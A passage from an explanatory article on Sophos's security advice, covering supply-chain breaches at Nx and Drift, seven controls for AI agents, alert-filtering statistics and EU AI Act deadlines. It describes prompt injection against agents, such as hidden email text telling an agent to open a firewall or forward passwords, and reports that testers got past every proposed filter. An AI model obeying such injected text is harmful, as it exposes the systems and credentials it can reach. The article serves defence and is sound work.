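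Patching and strong authentication work the same way no matter how quickly an attacker can write malware, and EDR can still look for the kind of familiar behaviour that Sophos found in the STAC6994 files.

Sophos wants companies to keep an inventory of every AI tool, agent and model, the credentials each can reach, and the connections each needs. The inventory doesn't stop attacks by itself, but a company can use it to decide which permissions to remove and which tokens to cancel after a supplier's breach. Drift's customers needed this detail because Google found on 28 August that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection, so checking only Salesforce was not enough.

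Sophos also recommends logging the prompts that staff and agents send to AI models, because the logs can reveal prompt injection or data theft. These logs would hold a lot of confidential material, and Sophos researchers have seen criminals claim that they may capture AI prompts during attacks. Companies should therefore protect the logs like any other sensitive database.

The Nx case shows that fast patching needs an exception for routine updates. The project the contributor was working on had a rule against installing packages less than seven days old. The rule would have blocked the poisoned package, which was 77 minutes old, but the project used an old version of its installer that silently ignored the rule. Even a one-day delay on routine updates would have stopped both the poisoned package and the malicious extension. A company can install urgent security fixes at once and let routine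 updates wait, provided someone checks that the delay works.

### Seven controls for AI agents

An agent that can read private data, process material from outsiders and send information out is an easy target for prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If an agent reads customers' emails and can also change the company's firewall, an attacker could send an email with hidden text telling it to open the firewall or forward a list of passwords. Multifactor authentication would not help because, according to a Sophos post on OpenClaw, anyone who can message such an agent effectively has its permissions.

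Filters that try to catch malicious instructions are unreliable. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar cites a test in which human attackers got past all 12 defences that researchers had proposed. He advises companies to assume that an attacker will eventually control the model, and to limit the damage with seven controls outside the model.

Three of the controls limit what the agent can reach:

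- **Sandboxing** confines the agent to certain files and connections. Many agent programs offer this but leave it off by default.
- **Credential isolation** keeps passwords and keys in a separate program, which adds them to the agent's requests. The agent never sees a key, but a hijacked agent may still be able to address a request to the attacker's server, and the key would go with it.
- **Sealed tools** close that gap. The agent can only choose a tool and fill in a few details, such as "list firewall rules", and a separate program makes the request in a fixed form.

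Network controls and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software also help a company block or notice an attack in progress. Network controls restrict where the agent can send data, and they flag large uploads or connections to newly registered websites. EDR monitors the computer on which the agent runs. It can't detect that an ordinary command, such as deleting a folder, is a mistake, and it can't monitor an agent running on a supplier's servers.

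The last two keep people in charge and stop an attack from spreading. A person must approve irreversible actions and any change to the agent's permissions, using a method the agent cannot imitate, such as a passkey. The company also checks what the agent writes to its long-term memory or passes to other agents. Without those checks, one malicious email could keep affecting the agent in later sessions or spread to a second agent that never read it.

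These controls slow work down and make agents less useful. An agent with sealed tools can't explore an unfamiliar service, and a person who gets 50 approval requests a day will start to approve them without reading. McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and reserving human review for rare, irreversible ones. He also says that he found no single project offering sealed tools in full, and that nobody has a reliable automatic way to detect poisoned memory.

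The seven controls would have done little to prevent the thefts at Drift and Context.ai, because the tokens were on the suppliers' systems. They fit the Nx case much better, because any program on the contributor's computer could access the GitHub token and one person could publish a release without approval. Nx now forbids staff from using GitHub's command-line tool directly, which left the token exposed, and requires a second person to approve each Nx Console release. It already had similar protections in place, but not everywhere. These changes are useful support for credential isolation and human approval, since Nx made them in response to its own breach and does not sell the controls.

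### Why faster investigation may not help

Sophos gives an example in which AI takes minutes to recommend how to contain an attack, but the customer's rules require a change request, a maintenance window and up to 48 hours for the work. If the investigation used to take four hours, the whole response took up to 52 hours. Cutting the investigation to ten minutes shortens that by only about 7%, to 48 hours and ten minutes. In Sophos' own cases, attackers typically reached the Active Directory server in 3.4 hours.

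A company can shorten the wait by deciding in advance which actions need no further approval. Disconnecting one laptop or cancelling one token is easy to reverse, so an analyst could do it immediately. Shutting down a payment system might still need a manager's decision. If the approval for disconnecting a laptop took 15 minutes, the response in the example would take 25 minutes, and the faster investigation would then make a difference.

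Sophos says slow approval "possibly" contributed to the rapid exploitation of the Ivanti and LiteLLM flaws. It gives no evidence of approval delays at any victim, so the 48-hour example is better read as illustrating a common problem.

### Why AI can't simply read everything

A company might hope to give all its security data to an AI model and ask it to find the attacks. The difficulty is that real attacks are extremely rare among the events that computers record, such as logins, file changes and network connections. Sophos puts the proportion of events that end in a critical investigation at close to one in ten billion. As a simplified example, suppose that one event in ten billion is a real attack, and that a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events:

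false alarms per attack = 10,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000,000

The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events but raises ten million false alarms for each real attack. At one minute per alarm, a person working without a break would need about 19 years to check them. A detector with a thousandth of that error rate would still raise 10,000 false alarms per real attack, which would take about a week of non-stop checking. This is the base-rate problem, which also affects attempts to identify AI use from coding style, though real cases are far rarer in attack detection.

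Cost is another obstacle. Over two weeks, one Sophos platform collected 11.8 trillion events. If each took 100 tokens to describe, and a model cost ten cents per million tokens, reading them all once would cost about $118 million.

Sophos therefore filters the data in stages, and Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles* gives the number left after each one:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
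| All events in two weeks | 11.8 trillion |
| Alerts from rules and specialised detectors | About 2.6 billion |
| After grouping related alerts | 251.4 million |
| After removing alerts known to be harmless | 211 million |
| Alerts rated high or critical | 138,917 |
| After a model closed the least likely threats | 81,573 |

The final number works out at fewer than 50 alerts per organisation, or three or four a day, which a small team can check. Two of these alerts led analysts to malware that was stealing passwords from a customer's computer. They confirmed the attack by checking less serious alerts from the same computer.

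The final model removed about 41% of the serious alerts, but simpler steps had already achieved most of the reduction. It was a conventional machine-learning model trained on analysts' past decisions, not a language model. The reduction alone does not show that the filtering is good, because a system that deleted every alert would reduce them even more. The important measure is how many real attacks the filtering misses. Sophos monitored this and accepted some missed alerts, since an attack usually sets off several, but it does not publish the rate.

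Sophos would use reasoning models after this filtering, to gather related evidence and explain what probably happened. But the July report cites research in which models that reasoned beyond about 7,000 tokens changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Sophos also advises companies to measure how long analysts spend checking AI output, to see whether the tool saves time overall.

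### How far to trust the advice

Sophos sells products for much of what it recommends. It introduced a new version of its network-monitoring product in November and planned to release AI Defense in October, according to Bannier in *SA struggles to bounce back from ransomware*. AI Defense shows which AI services employees use and can warn or block those who use unapproved ones.

But some of the advice does little to help Sophos sell products. In June, the company wrote that attackers' use of AI agents "does not change how defenders should protect themselves", which gives customers little reason to buy something new. McKerchar names free, open-source tools for several of the seven controls and says companies can often use equipment they already have. A small company could begin its inventory in a spreadsheet. It could also require approval before staff connect new apps to their work accounts.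 This probably requires only a change of settings and might have prevented the Vercel breach.

In *Why Sophos Has Become Its Own AI Test Lab*, McKerchar says that nobody, including Sophos, has fully worked out how to secure AI agents. He cites an estimate that fewer than 35,000 of the world's roughly 359 million businesses, or about one in 10,000, employ a chief information security officer. Most of the others could not build the more complex controls themselves, and McKerchar points them towards Sophos Fusion. He is probably right that they need help, but they could also give agents less access or delay using them.

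Government agencies support several of the basics. Britain's NCSC is urging consumers to replace passwords with passkeys, according to Help Net Security. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) warned IT managers about the Nx Console attack, and Corgea, a security company, notes that CISA added the malicious extension to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Like Sophos, CISA's patching directive calls for fixing the most dangerous flaws within days, but it puts more emphasis on deciding which flaws can wait. These measures don't test the seven controls for agents, so the case for those controls still relies mainly on engineering arguments and individual breaches.

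Sophos's July report says that high-risk AI systems must comply fully with the EU AI Act in 2026, but that deadline has since been postponed. The EU had already adopted the change when the report came out on 22 July, but it did not take effect until 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. The Act's transparency duties were not postponed in the same way, and Cobalt, a law firm, notes that they have applied since 2 August 2026.
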